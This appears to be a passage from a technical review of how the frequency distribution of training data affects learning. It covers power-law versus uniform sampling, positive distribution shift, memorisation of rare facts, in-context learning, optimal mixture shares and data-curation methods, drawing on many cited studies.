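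The exponent therefore has to balance faster early learning against slower learning of rare examples. In state tracking, with the rearrangements in numerical order, α = 0.5 and α = 0.75 were too close to uniform, and the model failed to learn the combined task. Values of 1, 1.25 and 1.5 all worked. The model trained with α = 1.5 improved fastest at first, but it took longer to learn the rarest rearrangements and had fallen behind by the end of training.

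### What the theorem leaves open

The two bounds favour the power law only when examples combine many skills. Uniform data needs at least about d^(k/2) examples and power-law data at most about d^(2α), so the theorem shows an advantage only if k is greater than 4α. For 100 skills and α = 1.5, without constants and logarithms, the numbers are:

| Skills per example (k) | Uniform, at least | Power law, at most |
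|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 8 | 100 million | 1 million |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 1 million |

The state-tracking experiment combined four rearrangements, so it falls in the first row, where the theorem doesn't establish any advantage. The arithmetic experiment used α = 1, which the theorem excludes. The power law may still help in such cases for the reasons the proof suggests, since an upper bound can be far above the true value, but the evidence for that comes from the experiments. The constant hidden in the last column also grows with k, though much more slowly than the requirement for uniform data.

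The lower bound covers learners that use the data only through approximate averages of the output multiplied by a function of the input. These include gradient descent on the squared error with fresh examples, but not Gaussian elimination. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, each example becomes a linear equation modulo 2, and elimination can find the signs from roughly d log d error-free examples drawn uniformly. Skew hurts this method because every skill must appear in at least one example. With 100 skills and α = 1.5, the rarest appears 24 times less often than under uniform sampling.

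Uniform data contains plenty of information about the task, but people train neural networks with gradient descent, which has trouble using that information.

The upper bound applies only to a model that already multiplies one number per skill, so the structure of the task is built in and training just has to find the signs. A transformer has to learn the structure as well. All the tasks are also synthetic, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and nearly all require several steps of reasoning. For isolated facts, where knowing one doesn't help with another, the second stage would add nothing, and a power law would leave too few examples of the rare facts.

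Wang and Gu's earlier finding that well-spread examples can speed up training doesn't contradict these results. They studied the distance between whole examples and did not test how often each skill should occur.

### Finding a hidden subset of bits

Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, studied the same kind of benefit more generally. They call a covariate shift positive if training on the shifted inputs makes it easier to do well on the original ones. They mainly argue that the gain is often computational, because the shift lets an ordinary algorithm learn in reasonable time what could in principle be learned from the original data. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, found a different kind of gain, which comes from changing only the proportions of the groups in the data and can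 occur even when the groups are unrelated.

Their first example is parity. An input is a list of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the output is the product of the bits in a hidden subset. The learner sees the sign of every bit but must find which bits are in the subset, whereas in the k-fold product task it is given the relevant items without their signs.

If the subset has k bits, on the order of k log d uniform examples contain enough information to identify it, but finding it is harder. If the subset has at least two bits, no single bit correlates with the output under uniform sampling, so a learner can't pick out the relevant bits one at a time. Gaussian elimination can find the subset if every label is correct, but it fails when some labels are wrong. Researchers widely conjecture that no efficient algorithm can then solve the problem from uniform data.

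Medvedev and colleagues trained a two-layer network to compute the parity of 25 bits out of 50. Half of the training inputs were uniform. In the other half, each bit was +1 with a probability of 98%, so on average one of the 50 bits was −1. In 37% of these biased inputs, exactly one bit is −1. The correct output then shows whether that bit is one of the 25, because it is −1 if the bit is included and +1 if it isn't.

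After a million training steps, only the network trained on the mixture did well on uniform test inputs, whether all the labels were correct or 2% or 5% of them were wrong. Training on biased inputs alone did not carry over to uniform ones, presumably because the network rarely had to multiply many negative signs. As in state tracking, the skewed examples let the model start learning, but it still needed examples from the rest of the range.

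Medvedev and colleagues also proved that a simple algorithm can learn any parity from a similar mixture, with a number of examples that grows roughly as d². The same mixture works for every hidden subset and every use distribution. For gradient descent on a slightly modified network, their guarantee requires on the order of d⁹ examples. Ignoring constants, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ for 50 bits, while the experiment used 64 million. The theory confirms that the shift can make learning tractable, but it is far from predicting how much data a real network needs.

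They obtained similar results for functions that depend on only a few bits in an arbitrary way. For these functions, they gave each bit its own random bias in half of the training inputs, and the saving in examples grew with the number of bits.

### Training data that give away the answer

A claim that shifted data can make a problem easy must restrict who chooses the data, because someone who knows the answer could hide it in the training distribution. For example, they could make one input twice as common as another to signal a 1, and equally common to signal a 0. Medvedev and colleagues proved that a specially built network can decode such signals and so learn any function that a circuit of moderate size can compute. They call this a form of cheating, and most of their results require a training distribution chosen without knowledge of the particular function. Under that rule, if standard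 assumptions in cryptography hold, no training distribution makes all circuits of moderate size efficiently learnable.

The parity result could still reflect a weakness of gradient descent, and a better learner might do just as well when its training data matches the test distribution. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) shows that, if one-way functions exist, matching is not always best, even when we can choose the best efficient algorithm for each training distribution. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography relies on them.

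The proof uses functions with a secret key of n bits. On almost every input, the output looks random to anyone without the key. On n special inputs, the outputs are the bits of the key itself. A learner trained on those n inputs soon learns the key and can then compute the function everywhere, but one trained on uniformly sampled inputs will almost never see any of them, because they make up only n of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. For n = 100, that is less than one in 10²⁸.

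Pérez-Guijarro notes that this construction depends on some examples being far more informative than others, and leaves open whether more natural cases exist. The result also requires a limit on computing time, because matching data contain enough information for a learner with unlimited time. It shows that matching isn't always optimal, but gives no reason to expect a gain in any particular application.

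### Worked steps as shifted training data

People already use a related kind of shift when they train language models on worked solutions. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained transformers on problems with every intermediate step written out, then gradually removed the steps until the models gave the answer directly. They proved that this procedure lets a simplified transformer learn parities, which are computationally hard to learn from inputs and final answers alone. Their experiments also suggest that a single mixture of long and short solutions may work without a gradual schedule. Removing steps goes beyond covariate shift because it changes the outputs the model has to produce as well as the inputs.

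The gain tended to come with lower accuracy when the inputs differed from the training data. In one set of tasks, the models kept a running total of up to 25 numbers and reported its remainder after division by a fixed number. Tsilivis and colleagues trained the models on uniform inputs and also tested them on inputs whose sums were biased. Accuracy on the biased inputs tended to fall as training removed more of the written steps. The researchers attribute this fall to shortcuts, which give the right answer on the inputs seen in training but generalise less well than working through the steps.

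## How models learn frequent and rare inputs

The transformers in the state-tracking experiments learned common rearrangements first and rare ones last. Models trained on natural text follow a similar order because natural data are already skewed. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, suggest that in language this skew comes from the way small patterns combine into larger ones. Larger patterns are more numerous, but each one is rarer. If each extra level of complexity brings ten times as many patterns, each used a twentieth as often, frequency falls with rank i roughly as i to the power −1.3, where 1.3 is log 20 divided by log 10. This shows how a power law could arise, but the growth rates are assumed rather than measured.

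### A simple model of frequency

Suppose a model has to learn many unrelated items, and each appearance of an item removes the same fraction of the remaining error on it. An item with frequency f then contributes

f · exp(−f·t/τ)

to the average loss at time t. The f in front is the item's weight in the average. The f in the exponent is there because common items get more practice, and the constant τ sets the speed of learning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, derive a formula of this kind for a small network whose items don't share parameters.

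An item's loss falls to 37% of its starting value at t = τ/f, which is 10τ for a frequency of 0.1 and 10,000τ for a frequency of 0.0001. If 1,000 items are equally frequent, each has a frequency of 0.001, and the model learns all of them around 1,000τ. The loss falls from 90% to 10% of its starting value as t increases 22-fold, so the drop looks like a step on a graph with a logarithmic time axis.

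Equal frequencies therefore produce one large step. Under Zipf's law, the steps for 1,000 items are spread from about 7τ for the most common to 7,500τ for the rarest, and they add up to a smooth curve:

| Time | Loss, 1,000 equally frequent items | Loss, 1,000 items under Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|
| 10τ | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 100τ | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1,000τ | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 10,000τ | 0.00005 | 0.017 |

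For a power law with α above 1 and a very long tail, the loss falls as t to the power −(α − 1)/α. At time t, the model has learned roughly the items with frequencies above τ/t, and the remaining loss is the combined frequency of the rarer ones. Halving the loss takes four times as much training when α = 2 and eight times as much when α = 1.5.

Each column of the table averages the loss over its own frequencies. If all the items are equally common in use, the model trained on Zipf data has a loss of 0.67 at 1,000τ, compared with 0.37 for the model trained on equal frequencies. If use follows Zipf's law, training on Zipf data gives the lower loss until about 2,000τ. After that, training on equal frequencies gives the lower loss, because the Zipf data keep repeating items the model already knows. The formula leaves out any help that common skills give in learning rare ones.

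The simple model also assumes that items don't interfere with each other. When Chen and colleagues compressed 1,024 features into 512 dimensions or fewer, their network learned common and rare features in parallel. For much of the training, the loss fell roughly as 1/t, whatever the skew. With α = 1.1 and no compression, it would have fallen only as t to the power −0.09. Large language models also have far more features than dimensions, so the simple model's exponent may not apply to them.

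### Steps inside a smooth curve

The order of learning carries over to language models, which train by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Wang and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Typically, a token's loss stayed high, fell over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. The same token's loss fell at a similar time when they repeated a run with a different random seed. The fall had nearly the same shape for tokens learned early and late, so they could reconstruct how fast the average loss fell just by counting the tokens the model learned at each point.

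The model tended to learn frequent tokens first, along with tokens it could predict from a few preceding ones. Tokens that needed more than 256 preceding tokens came last. The model also learned general prose before code. Frequency is therefore only one influence on the order of learning, and in natural text it is hard to separate from difficulty.

To control difficulty directly, Wang and colleagues generated 51.2 million arithmetic expressions using addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 23. They used a problem's length, from 1 to 10, as its difficulty. One transformer trained on equal numbers of problems of each length. Another trained on 51.2 million problems whose lengths followed a power law with an exponent of 2, so 65% had length 1 and 0.6% had length 10.

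When all lengths were equally common, the average loss fell in a nearly straight line, with no clear power law. The transformer still learned short expressions first and long ones last. The simple frequency model doesn't explain this order, because it predicts the same learning time for equally frequent items.

The transformer trained on the skewed mixture learned problems in largely the same order as the other transformer. Wang and colleagues tested both on the same 10,000 problems, evenly divided by length, and 5,955 of these had a measurable learning time in both runs. For those problems, the correlation between the two orders was 0.87, with weaker agreement for problems learned late. The hard problems were also the rare ones in the skewed data, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if hard problems were common.

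Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model benefits from problems well beyond its current ability. They resumed training from three intermediate points, after replacing 5% of the data with wrong answers to problems that the original run never learned. Over the next 10,000 steps, the loss was almost the same as in normal training, which suggests that correct answers to those problems had been no more useful than wrong ones, at least over that period.

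### Skew in classification and next-token prediction

Skew also affects how much data a model needs. In a 2021 theory by Marcus Hutter, a learner stores each item with its label and gets an item right only if it has appeared in training. After P examples, the average error is the sum of f(1 − f)ᴾ over all items, which is close to the sum of f·exp(−f·P). The second sum is the formula from the simple model with P in place of t/τ, so the error falls as P to the power −(α − 1)/α.

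This theory doesn't cover new combinations of familiar parts, which make up most real inputs. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) studied such combinations with an artificial grammar in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*. A label expands into a few symbols, each of these expands into further symbols, and after L layers the result is a string. Each layer has v possible symbols, and each symbol has m possible expansions, called production rules. In one layer, the rule frequencies followed a power law.

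The first task was classification, where a network has to recover the label from the string. When all rules were equally common, the error dropped abruptly at around v·mᴸ examples. When they were skewed, the network learned the rule with frequency f after about

v · m^(L−1) / f

examples. Common rules came first, and the abrupt drop became a power law with the same exponent as in Hutter's theory. With 25 symbols, 25 rules per symbol and two layers, the abrupt drop comes at around 15,600 examples. The power law takes over well after the first 625.

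In next-token prediction, skew changed the details of the learning curve and the loss it finally approached, but not its exponent. A network improves at this task by using context from further back, and learning each extra layer of the grammar takes about m² times as many examples. With eight rules and 32 symbols, each layer takes 64 times the data and cuts the remaining avoidable loss to about a quarter, whatever the skew.

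This result suggests that word frequency alone doesn't explain why language models improve smoothly. It also fits the finding that models are late to learn tokens that need a long context. But the grammar has a fixed structure and only one skewed layer, so the result can't show how much each cause contributes in real text.

### Rare facts in large models

Isolated facts are closer to the unrelated items of the simple model. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

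People given the source text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that rare questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model without the documents for selected questions. Its accuracy fell markedly on the questions that originally had many documents, which suggests that frequency itself matters. Collecting more text of the same kind may not help much with rare facts. Across five large text collections, rank correlations between document counts were 0.87 to 0.97, so facts that were rare in one collection were usually rare in the others.

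Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar pattern in 34 models that link images and text. Across 4,029 concepts, each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency brought a roughly equal gain in performance. The trend persisted after they removed, from 200 million training samples, the 50 million most similar to the test data. If models learn each concept in a sudden step, but at different frequencies for different concepts, averaging over the concepts would produce a gradual slope like this one.

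Larger models learn rarer facts. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested three families of models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2) on 14,000 questions and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. For each model, the paper found the popularity above which the model answered 60% of questions correctly. Within each family, this threshold fell roughly as a power of model size.

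Larger models perform better on average but still fail on rare knowledge, according to a survey of the field by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. *RPDR* (2026) reports that models also tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones and often give false answers as a result.

### A minimum share of the mixture

In the simple model, enough training teaches every item, however rare. Gu and colleagues found that this can fail when a model learns from a mixture. They generated biographies of invented people, each with five facts such as a birth date and an employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. With 320,000 biographies, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 25% of the mixture or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. With 1.28 million biographies, the accuracy of a model with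 410 million parameters was near zero when biographies made up 30% of the mixture, but reached 80% when they made up 40%.

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of the facts.

Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to limited capacity. A model can store only so much information (about two bits per parameter, by one estimate), and the average loss is lowest when each bit goes where it reduces the loss most. A bit used for a fact lowers the loss in proportion to the fact's frequency. A bit used for web text lowers it a lot in a small model and less in a large one, which has already captured the most useful patterns. Storing a fact is worthwhile only if its frequency exceeds a threshold that depends on the capacity M:

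f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(β+1)

Here β is the exponent with which loss on web text falls as the model grows. Gu and colleagues estimated β at 0.28, so the threshold should fall with an exponent of 1.28. They measured an exponent of 1.15 using biographies of varying frequency. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

The theory also implies that deleting data can help. When Gu and colleagues kept half of the 1.28 million biographies without changing their total share of the mixture, each remaining biography appeared twice as often, and accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. Keeping 62.5% left accuracy near zero.

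The jumps are sharp partly because all the biographies in a set were equally common and about equally hard to learn. Real collections are more varied, so each fact may have its own threshold, and average accuracy may rise gradually. Even so, a small model's failure on a specialised subject is a poor predictor of how a larger model would do with the same mixture.

### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

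Some examples appear only once in the training data. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that an accurate classifier has to memorise the labels of many of these examples. By his definition, a model has memorised an example's label if it gives that label after training on the example but would be unlikely to give it if the example were left out.

A class such as "bird" is a mixture of many groups, which differ in species, pose and background. A few groups are common and most are rare. A group that appears once in a sample of n examples may have a true frequency of around 1/n, in which case it will probably matter in use, or it may be an outlier so rare that it will hardly ever turn up again. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. Memorising an outlier brings almost no benefit, but ignoring an example from a more common group can lower accuracy on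 the whole group. To get close to the best possible accuracy, a learner therefore has to memorise both.

Feldman calculates how much error rises when a model ignores groups that appear only once in its training data, using 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law and a sample of n = 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group, and those groups have an average frequency of 0.47/n, so together they make up 0.17 × 0.47, or 8%, of future inputs. With ten equally common classes, a model that guessed on these inputs would get a tenth of them right, so its error would rise by about 7 percentage points. The lowest possible error in this example is about 15%, because many groups never appear in the sample.

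The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If a group has only one label and nothing else in the data indicates the right answer, that label is the best guess, provided it is more likely to be right than any other. If the group has many other examples, they reveal the error, and memorising the wrong label can do harm.

The calculation assumes that other groups give little help in predicting a rare group's label. Where a network can predict the label from similar groups, ignoring single examples reduces accuracy less. Some evidence from real networks fits the theory. Training methods that protect privacy limit memorisation, and Feldman cites one that reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same model trained without privacy protection. Such methods can also reduce accuracy in other ways, so the failure to memorise rare examples may not explain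 the whole gap.

More direct tests on images and text have since supported the theory, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025). The survey also reports that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

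### Memorising or inferring from context

A transformer can sometimes handle a rare item it hasn't memorised if the input contains the necessary information. This is called in-context learning, and the skew of the training data affects whether it develops. Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth character to label (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2022). In 90% of the sequences, the ninth character's class had already appeared three times, so the transformer could either copy the label from the context or recall it from earlier training.

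They then tested inference from context using unfamiliar characters with newly assigned labels, and memory using familiar characters with no matching example in the context. With 12,800 equally common classes, the transformers inferred from context but memorised nothing. As the skew increased, they became better at recalling the ten most common classes and worse at using the context. At a Zipf exponent of 1, close to that of natural languages, they did well on both tests. The ten most common classes then made up about 29% of the data, so the transformers saw them often enough to memorise them, while the many rare classes still made it useful to learn to use the context. The transformers did not memorise the rare classes at any skew.

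Skewed data did not produce in-context learning unless the context was also useful during training. In-context learning improved as more of the training sequences repeated the class the model had to predict. Older networks that read a sequence one item at a time never learned to use the context when trained on the same data.

*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) extended this result to reasoning in several steps. Russin and colleagues trained transformers on 100 orderings of the same items, each ordering marked by its own cue. Given that Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, for example, a network would have to work out that Max is taller than Zoe. They varied how often each ordering appeared using Zipf distributions with 14 exponents from 0 (uniform) to 10, and trained ten networks for each exponent.

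Training on more even data made the networks better at reasoning through new orderings given in the context, while more skewed data made them better at recalling familiar orderings without help. Networks trained with exponents from 2 to 4 did well at both, higher than the 1 in the earlier experiment. The best exponent evidently depends on the task and the number of items. With 100 orderings and an exponent of 2, the most common ordering already makes up 61% of the training data.

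Networks also memorised less when examples conflicted. Russin and colleagues took trained networks and trained them further on between one and ten new orderings. As the number of orderings grew, recall fell more steeply when the orderings ranked the same items differently than when each ordering had its own items.

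## Choosing training proportions between natural and equal

Suppose the engineer in the running example can choose how many of the 100 training parcels weigh less than 1 kg. Copying the use distribution means 90 light parcels and 10 heavy ones, and treating the two groups equally means 50 of each. The split that gives the lowest average error in use is often somewhere between the two.

### The best share for each group

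Medvedev and colleagues, in *Shift is Good*, worked out the best shares under two assumptions. The error in each group falls as a power of the number of training examples from that group, and examples from one group don't help with any other. Write pₖ for group k's share of the inputs in use, qₖ for its share of the training data, and N for the total number of training examples. The average error in use is then

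L(q) = Σ pₖ · A / (qₖN)^α

where A sets the size of the errors and α sets how fast they fall. (This α describes a learning curve. It is not the exponent of a power-law distribution.)

At the best mix, swapping an example from one group for an example from another can't lower the average, so one more example must be worth the same in every group. Its worth in group k is proportional to pₖ / qₖ^(1+α). Setting this equal across groups gives

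qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/(1+α))

An exponent of 1 would give natural shares and an exponent of 0 would give equal shares. Since 1/(1+α) is between 0 and 1, the best shares lie between natural and equal. When the error falls as 1/n, as it does in many simple statistical problems, α is 1 and the best shares are proportional to the square roots of the natural shares. In the running example, √0.9 is three times √0.1, so the engineer should collect 75 light parcels and 25 heavy ones.

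| Training examples below and above 1 | Average error in use if error is 1/n | Average error in use if error is 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| Grid over values, 10 and 90 | 0.091 | 0.295 |
| Natural shares, 90 and 10 | 0.020 | 0.126 |
| Equal shares, 50 and 50 | 0.020 | 0.141 |
| Best shares, 75 and 25 (for 1/√n, 81 and 19) | 0.016 | 0.123 |

With natural shares, the engineer would need 125 examples to do as well as the best mix does with 100 in the first column, and about 106 in the second. (A figure caption in the paper gives α = 2 for the second case, but its numbers are for α = 1/2.) The grid does badly because even spacing over weights gives the rare group nine times as many examples as the common one, which goes past equal shares rather than falling between natural and equal.

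Natural and equal shares tie in the first column because error there falls as 1/n, where n is a group's number of examples. With natural shares, group k has pₖN examples and an error of 1/(pₖN). Multiplying by its share in use, pₖ, gives 1/N whatever the size of the group, so two groups add up to 2/N. With equal shares, both groups have N/2 examples and an error of 2/N, so the average is also 2/N. Natural shares give the common group too many examples and equal shares give the rare group too many, which raises the average error by the same amount in both cases. Every mix between 50/50 and 90/10 does better than both, so a rough estimate of the use distribution is enough to gain something.

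Natural shares give lower error than equal shares when error falls more slowly than 1/n, as in the second column, and equal shares give lower error when it falls faster. For example, if error falls as 1/n², it is 0.0011 with natural shares and 0.0004 with equal shares.

### Many groups, and groups that differ

Equal shares require far more data than natural shares when there are many small groups and learning is slow. Suppose one group makes up 90% of the inputs the model receives in use, 99 others share the remaining 10%, and α is 0.28. The formula reduces the large group's share of the training data from 90% to 67%, and the model reaches the same error as with natural shares using 23% less data. Equal shares would reduce the large group's share to 1%, and the model would need about 18 times as much data as with natural shares to reach that error.

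Groups may also differ in difficulty, so that the constant A varies from group to group. In that case, pₖ in the formula becomes pₖAₖ. For instance, if heavy parcels had nine times the error of light ones after the same number of examples, equal shares would be exactly right.

If error falls more slowly for one group than for the others, that group's best share of the training data grows with the size of the dataset. Suppose error falls as 1/n for light parcels but only as 1/√n for heavy ones, where n is the number of training examples from that group. If heavy parcels are 10% of the inputs in use, their best share of the training data is 37% with 100 examples in total and 68% with 10,000. Choosing a share between natural and equal is therefore a rule for groups that are about equally hard to learn.

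Medvedev and colleagues also proved, more generally, that with three or more unrelated groups, natural shares are almost never exactly the best, whatever the learning algorithm, unless more data makes no difference to any group. The theorem doesn't guarantee a large gain from changing the shares, and in the second column of the table the gain is only 3%.

*Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones* (González and Abu-Mostafa, 2015) had already shown that a mismatch can lower the error even without any knowledge of the function to be learned. The simulations, described in a doctoral thesis (Gonzalez, 2015), used inputs between −1 and 1 and 31 candidate distributions, some flat, some bell-shaped and some lopsided. For each pair of distributions, a model learned 1,000 random functions from 100 examples, once with examples drawn from the distribution it would be used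 on and once with examples drawn from the other.

The mismatched data won more than half of the runs for only 14% of the pairs, so matching was still the safer choice. The winning training distributions were sometimes more spread out than the use distribution and sometimes less, so flattening the data would not have produced them. Gonzalez calls the best training distribution for a given use the "dual distribution".

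### Memorising separate items

A fact unrelated to any other forms its own group, and a model that memorises needs to see it only once. For such facts, the best mix makes the error fall at a faster rate as data grows, as well as improving the constant factor. If the frequencies of facts in use follow a power law with an exponent a above 1, the error under natural sampling falls with the amount of data N as N^(−(a−1)/a), as in Hutter's theory. Medvedev and colleagues show that the best sampling distribution improves this to N^(−(a−1)). With a = 1.5, halving the error takes four times as much data under the best distribution, compared with eight times under natural sampling.

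For an endless list of items with a = 1.5, 1,000 examples chosen in different ways leave these shares of future inputs unlearned:

| Choice of 1,000 examples | Future inputs not memorised |
|---|---|
| Random draws from the use distribution | 9.4% |
| Random draws from the best distribution | 4.4% |
| Random draws, uniform over the 1,000 most common items | 38% |
| Each of the 1,000 most common items once | 2.4% |

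The best distribution evens out the proportions of the common items, because a second copy of a known fact is wasted. It also leaves out everything beyond roughly the 670th item as too rare to be worth an example, so it would be a poor choice for anyone who cares about the rarest items for their own sake. Uniform random draws do worst because they miss 37% of the 1,000 items, including some of the most common.

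Flattening can also help a model learn skills that it has to combine. Medvedev and colleagues invented 100,000 skills, each a random rule for turning one digit into another, and trained a network of about 50 million parameters to apply chains of 10 to 50 of them. Skill frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of 1.5, both in training and in use. When they replaced 30% of the training data with exercises on single skills, each skill equally likely, the network reached an error of 6.5% on ten-skill chains after 1.7 billion tokens instead of 4.1 billion. On 50-skill chains, it needed 1.8 billion tokens instead of 3.8 billion to reach an error of 13%.

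This seems to contradict the earlier experiments in which a power law over skills made learning faster. The findings probably differ because this network wrote out every intermediate result. Each skill therefore got its own feedback, and the network didn't have to learn the common skills before it could learn anything from the rare ones. The drills differed from the chains in both form and frequency, so the flat distribution may not be the only cause of the improvement.

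### Groups that help each other

Data from one group usually helps with others. In the simplest model, each group's error is the sum of a term that depends on the total amount of data and a term that depends on the group's own examples. The mix can't change the first term, so including it doesn't change the best shares.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, analysed a richer case, in which a target group and an auxiliary group follow the same linear relation but their inputs vary in different ways. A model is slow to learn the effect of anything that hardly varies in its training data, so an auxiliary group can help if it varies where the target group doesn't. Suppose the variance along direction j is j^(−α₁) in the target group and j^(−α₂) in the auxiliary group, and write δ for α₁ − α₂. With n target examples and n₂ auxiliary ones, the information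 about direction j, on the scale that matters for the target, is roughly

n + n₂ · j^δ

If δ is positive, the target data supply most of the information about the first few directions, and the auxiliary data supply most of it about the rest. Wu and colleagues proved that a model trained on the mixture improves faster as data are added than a model trained on either source alone only if δ is above 1 and the auxiliary set is of intermediate size. If the auxiliary set is too small, it adds information only about directions that the target data already cover well. If the auxiliary set is at least as large as the target set, the target examples no longer affect the rate of improvement.

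With α₁ = 3.2 and α₂ = 1.2, values from one of their simulations, and n₂ = n^(0.75), the error falls as n^(−0.77) with target data alone, n^(−0.75) with auxiliary data alone and n^(−0.875) with both. Ignoring constants, adding about 32,000 auxiliary examples to a million target examples would cut the error to a quarter. Whenever δ is positive, n auxiliary examples also reduce the error more in the long run than n examples from the target group.

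They also trained small language models, with 81.5 million parameters, to predict text from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The target data grew from about 4 million to 20 million tokens, and the auxiliary text came from six other sources. When the amount of auxiliary data grew in proportion to the target data raised to the power 1.25, the loss fell faster with the mixture than with either source alone. It did not fall noticeably faster at powers of 0.75 or 1.75. The auxiliary text contained relatively more of the tokens that are rare on StackExchange, and the advantage disappeared when the two sources had similar token frequencies. These results resemble the theory only loosely, because the theorem requires a power below 1 and the successful power was 1.25.

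### How language-model mixtures are set

Developers of language models have to decide how much of the training text should be web pages, code, books and so on. These sources help each other in irregular ways, so people mostly find the shares by experiment. Wu and colleagues sort the methods of recent years into a few families:

- Some methods tune the shares on a small proxy model and use them for the large one. DoReMi is an early example.
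- RegMix and similar methods predict performance from the shares, then pick the mixture with the best prediction. Related "mixing laws" express the loss as a formula in the shares and the amount of training.
- Skill-It, Aioli and ADO adjust the data during the training run, according to how the model is progressing.
- AutoScale tunes mixtures at small training budgets and extrapolates them to larger ones, because the best mixture changes with the budget.

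The parcel example with two learning rates shows why the budget matters. A small proxy can also undervalue a source because it may learn nothing from text that a larger model would learn well, as with the invented biographies. Wu and colleagues also cite 2026 work showing that small changes in training settings can affect which mixture is chosen.

Several of these studies aimed for low loss on a fixed mixture of sources, such as the Pile, a public collection of text. According to Medvedev and colleagues, the best training shares still differed from those in the test mixture, largely because sources help each other in irregular ways. Their formula would flatten the shares only mildly if learning is slow. With α = 0.28, a source that makes up 1% of use should get 2.7% of the training data.

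A formula can also set a source's share higher than its available text can fill. The text then has to be repeated, and a model learns less from a repeated page than from a new one. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats every example as new.

### Spreading out unlabelled data

Most web data come without group labels, so people who want to even out the data need another way to recognise what is common, such as measuring distances between examples. Wang and Gu built their evenly spread fine-tuning set by starting from a random example and repeatedly adding the one farthest from everything chosen so far. On a single processor, a 13-billion-parameter model reached a training loss of 0.31 in 148 minutes with 10,000 spread-out examples, 281 minutes with 10,000 random ones and 562 minutes with all 20,000.

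These times overstate the benefit, because each model's loss was measured on its own training set. Wang and Gu report that the loss on spread-out data was lower even before the model had trained on it, so those examples were probably easier. In a second comparison, with 4,500 examples, half of the "random" set was chosen for being close together, so it doesn't represent ordinary data well.

For billions of images, clustering is more practical. *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning* (Vo, Khalidov and colleagues, 2024) uses k-means, which places a chosen number of centres so that the data points are close to their nearest centre. Taking the same number of images from each cluster doesn't fully balance the data, because k-means puts more centres where the data are dense. For data along a line, the density of centres is proportional to the cube root of the density of data. In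 the running example, the data are 81 times as dense below 1 as above it, so the centres would still be 4.3 times as dense there.

To fix this, Vo and colleagues cluster the centres, then cluster the new centres, and so on. In the example, a second round lowers the ratio to 1.6. Finally, they sample evenly down the resulting tree. In their tests on web images, satellite images and text, models trained on data chosen this way learned better features than models trained on the raw data, and features at least as good as those learned from hand-picked collections.

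Web data has a lot of imbalance for such methods to reduce. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) divided a public collection of captioned images into 50,000 clusters. The average cluster held about 12,000 images, but a few topics were enormous and a great many were tiny. Its method draws a new sample in every pass through the data, so the model isn't confined to one fixed subset.

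The most informative comparison is in *DINOv3* (2025), which describes an image network trained without labels. Its developers started with 17 billion images from Instagram and used five levels of clustering to select a balanced 1.7 billion. They also built a second set by retrieval, which means searching the pool for images similar to those in chosen reference collections. In shorter test runs, they compared the raw images, each method alone and a mixture that also included some standard collections:

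| Training data | ImageNet objects | Objects in unusual settings | Plant and animal species | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Balanced by cluster | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieved | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Balancing helped most with species and landmarks, where the tests depend on things that are rare in ordinary photographs. Retrieval, which pulls the training distribution towards expected uses, did better than balancing on ImageNet and species. The mixture scored highest in every column, although it had an advantage on ImageNet because it contained ImageNet's training images.

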